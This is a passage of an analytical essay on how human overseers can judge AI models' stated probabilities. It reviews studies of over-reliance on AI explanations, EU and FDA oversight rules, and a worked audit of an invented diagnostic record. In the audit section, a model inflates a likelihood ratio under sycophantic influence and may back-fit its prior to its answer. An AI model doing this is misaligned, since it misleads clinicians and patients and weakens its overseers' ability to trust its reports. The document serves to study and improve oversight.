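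People can learn to use even poorly calibrated confidence figures if they find out which answers were correct. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged in 50 rounds whether an AI's answer was correct, using only its stated confidence, and learned the truth after each round. When the AI was overconfident, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. They had more trouble when the scale was reversed, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of them never properly learned this. The task was unusually easy, because someone who knew the pattern could have been right 97% of the time. Language models' stated confidence is much less informative, and a doctor may wait weeks to learn a diagnosis or never learn it.

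Without feedback, people are bad at judging from a model's explanation whether its answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read models' explanations and estimated how likely the answers were to be right. Given one right and one wrong answer, they rated the right one higher only 59% to 60% of the time, while the models' token probabilities were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

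People's confidence tracked accuracy better when the wording ("I am not sure", "I am sure") matched the model's token probability. But their own answers didn't improve, since knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't provide a better one. A stated update might help more, because a reader who knows the true base rate can substitute it for the stated prior and recalculate.

Seeing a model's reasoning may make people less likely to use what they know. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people screen job candidates with an AI's help. In the second half, participants also saw a personality score and were told that the AI didn't have it. The score raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points when the AI showed no reasoning, but only by 15.0 points when it showed its reasoning at length. The loss is small, but an overseer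 needs knowledge the model lacks to correct its prior.

AI answers can sway doctors too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. No group saw the AI's answer without sources, so the gain may have come from the answer alone.

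The study also looked at cases in which a physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. A supporting source was weak evidence that the AI was right. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, the reported percentages imply that one appeared for 143 of the AI's 168 right answers and 11 of its 24 wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. These numbers are small, and physicians who already found the AI's answer plausible may have judged its sources more generously.

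Physicians usually reject an AI's output when they see mistakes in its reasoning. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), they rejected the reasoning in 50 cases because it was circular or contained invented facts, and in 49 of these they also rejected the final output. They still trusted about a quarter of the wrong outputs overall. A stated update with a bad prior but correct arithmetic has no visible mistake. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when it came with visual explanations.

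Written reasoning can help when readers can check it. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people logic questions from a law school entrance exam and an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw the AI's written explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers and 47.0% for those who saw its probabilities. On visual puzzles, neither explanations nor probabilities clearly improved on the answer alone. The groups had only 20 people each, but the difference between the two tasks makes sense, because a logic question contains everything a reader needs to test the argument. A reader can also check the arithmetic of a stated update directly, but needs outside data to check the prior and the likelihood ratios.

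Showing the case against an answer may also help. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates science and mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with AI answers, half of which were wrong. The percentages below are calculated from the accuracy figures they report.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
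|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only seeing arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't fully support this, since people who saw the model's reasoning were right just as often (60.4%) as those who saw both sides. But people who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, which matters more to an overseer. With 25 people per group, the differences could be partly due to chance. A stated update can include evidence against its conclusion, as likelihood ratios below 1, but only if the model lists that evidence.

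A detailed record could discourage people from looking things up. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw uncertainty marked on the relations within an answer clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches. It therefore seems safer to have a program compare the record with outside data and show the overseer only the mismatches, but nobody has tested this either.

### What the law requires and what systems record

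Articles 12 and 14 of the EU's AI Act set logging and oversight requirements for high-risk AI systems, but neither requires a system to state probabilities. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work in use. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can interpret its output, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging requirement starts on 2 December 2027 for systems in certain listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for those in products that EU safety law already covers.

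*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* reports that companies typically log inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. Such a log would include a stated update as part of the output. The timestamps would show whether the model wrote its prior before it received the evidence, and the tool calls would show whether a simulation it reported had actually run.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), explains which software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), one of the four conditions for exemption is that the software must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on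 those recommendations. Software that fails this condition may still be sold as a regulated device. The law firm Frier Levitt's list of what the FDA recommends that developers disclose includes the intended patients, the required inputs, and a plain description of how they developed and validated the algorithm, but not probabilities.

A developer might offer doctors a model's stated update as the basis for its recommendation. But if the model chose the numbers to fit its answer, a doctor would be reviewing an argument for the recommendation, not what produced it. The FDA also considers how urgent the decision is, according to the National Law Review. In an emergency, a doctor has little time to review either the argument or what produced the recommendation.

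No deployed system seems to keep an explicit record of its probabilities and how evidence changed them. Filbry and colleagues note that even AI systems built for science, which constantly have to weigh hypotheses, rank them by rules of thumb or experimental scores. LEAP stores a likelihood for every item of evidence, but it is a research system for forecasting.

### Auditing one record

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's explanation as an argument that people can evaluate rather than as an account of how the model reasoned. An audit can start by evaluating that argument and then test for hidden influences.

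Suppose a clinic uses a model to assess patients for *Schistosoma haematobium*, a parasitic worm that infects the urinary tract. The clinic treats patients above 80% immediately and gives everyone else a second test. For one patient, the model writes:

| Step | Model's figure |
|---|---|
| Prior | 20% |
| Patient reports blood in the urine: ratio | 3 |
| Test strip detects blood in the urine: ratio | 4 |
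| AI-assisted microscopy is positive: ratio | 7.6 |
| Posterior | 96% |

The clinician who asked had also written "I'm fairly sure it's schistosomiasis", which isn't in the record. The case is invented, except for the likelihood ratio for microscopy. The overseer makes six checks, starting with the one that takes the least work and ending with the one that takes the most.

| Check | What it could catch | Result here | Corrected estimate |
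|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the logs | A prior written after the evidence, or a calculation that never ran | The prior came first | 96% |
| 2. Redo the arithmetic | A slip, or evidence used but not listed | The posterior follows | 96% |
| 3. Compare the prior with clinic records | A wrong base rate | 10% of similar patients are infected | 91% |
| 4. Compare the ratios with outside data | An overrated or underrated finding | No clear error | 91% |
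| 5. Ask whether findings overlap | The same evidence counted twice | The test strip adds a ratio of 1.2, not 4 | 75% |
| 6. Remove remarks the record doesn't cite | A hidden influence, including sycophancy | The ratio for reported blood falls from 3 to 2 | 67% |

In the third check, the overseer finds that the model's 20% came from a survey of schoolchildren, who are infected more often than this clinic's patients. Without this check, the overseer would have approved the record.

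For the fourth check, the review *Accuracy of AI-assisted diagnostic tools for Schistosoma haematobium* gives the combined ratio of 7.6 for a positive result. If the published ratios for reported blood run from 1.5 to 4, the model's ratio of 3 passes even though it is inflated.

The fifth check changes the decision. Most patients who report blood in their urine also have a positive test strip, whether or not they are infected, so the strip adds little evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for the strip, the estimate falls below 80% and the patient gets a second test.

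In the sixth check, the overseer deletes the clinician's remark and asks for the ratio in 25 fresh chats to average out noise. The average is 2. To test for sycophancy, the overseer repeats the question 25 times with the remark attributed to another clinician, as in *BASIL*. If the average is then 2.1, most of the increase came from who was asking. If it is 3, the model raises the ratio for any clinician's opinion, and the overseer should find out how often such opinions are right. A clinic could run the first two checks on every record, but would probably run the sixth only on a sample.

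Some errors would pass all six checks. If the microscope's software often mistakes debris in bloody urine for worm eggs, the ratio of 7.6 is right for the average patient but too high for this one, and the clinic will know that only if it has counted such cases. The patient may also have had treatment last month that nobody recorded in the notes.

The audit can't rule out back-fitting either. That hardly matters for this patient, because the 67% is now based mostly on the clinic's data, but the overseer may not check the next patient's record so carefully.

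Deleting text can't reveal a bias that is present in every chat, such as a tendency to overestimate infection in everyone from a certain district. The clinic has to compare many estimates with outcomes to find that kind of bias. If only 67% of the patients to whom the model gives a 96% chance of infection are infected, about 30 reliable second tests would probably show the error. But the clinic treats those patients without a second test, so it will never see the error unless it retests a random sample of them.
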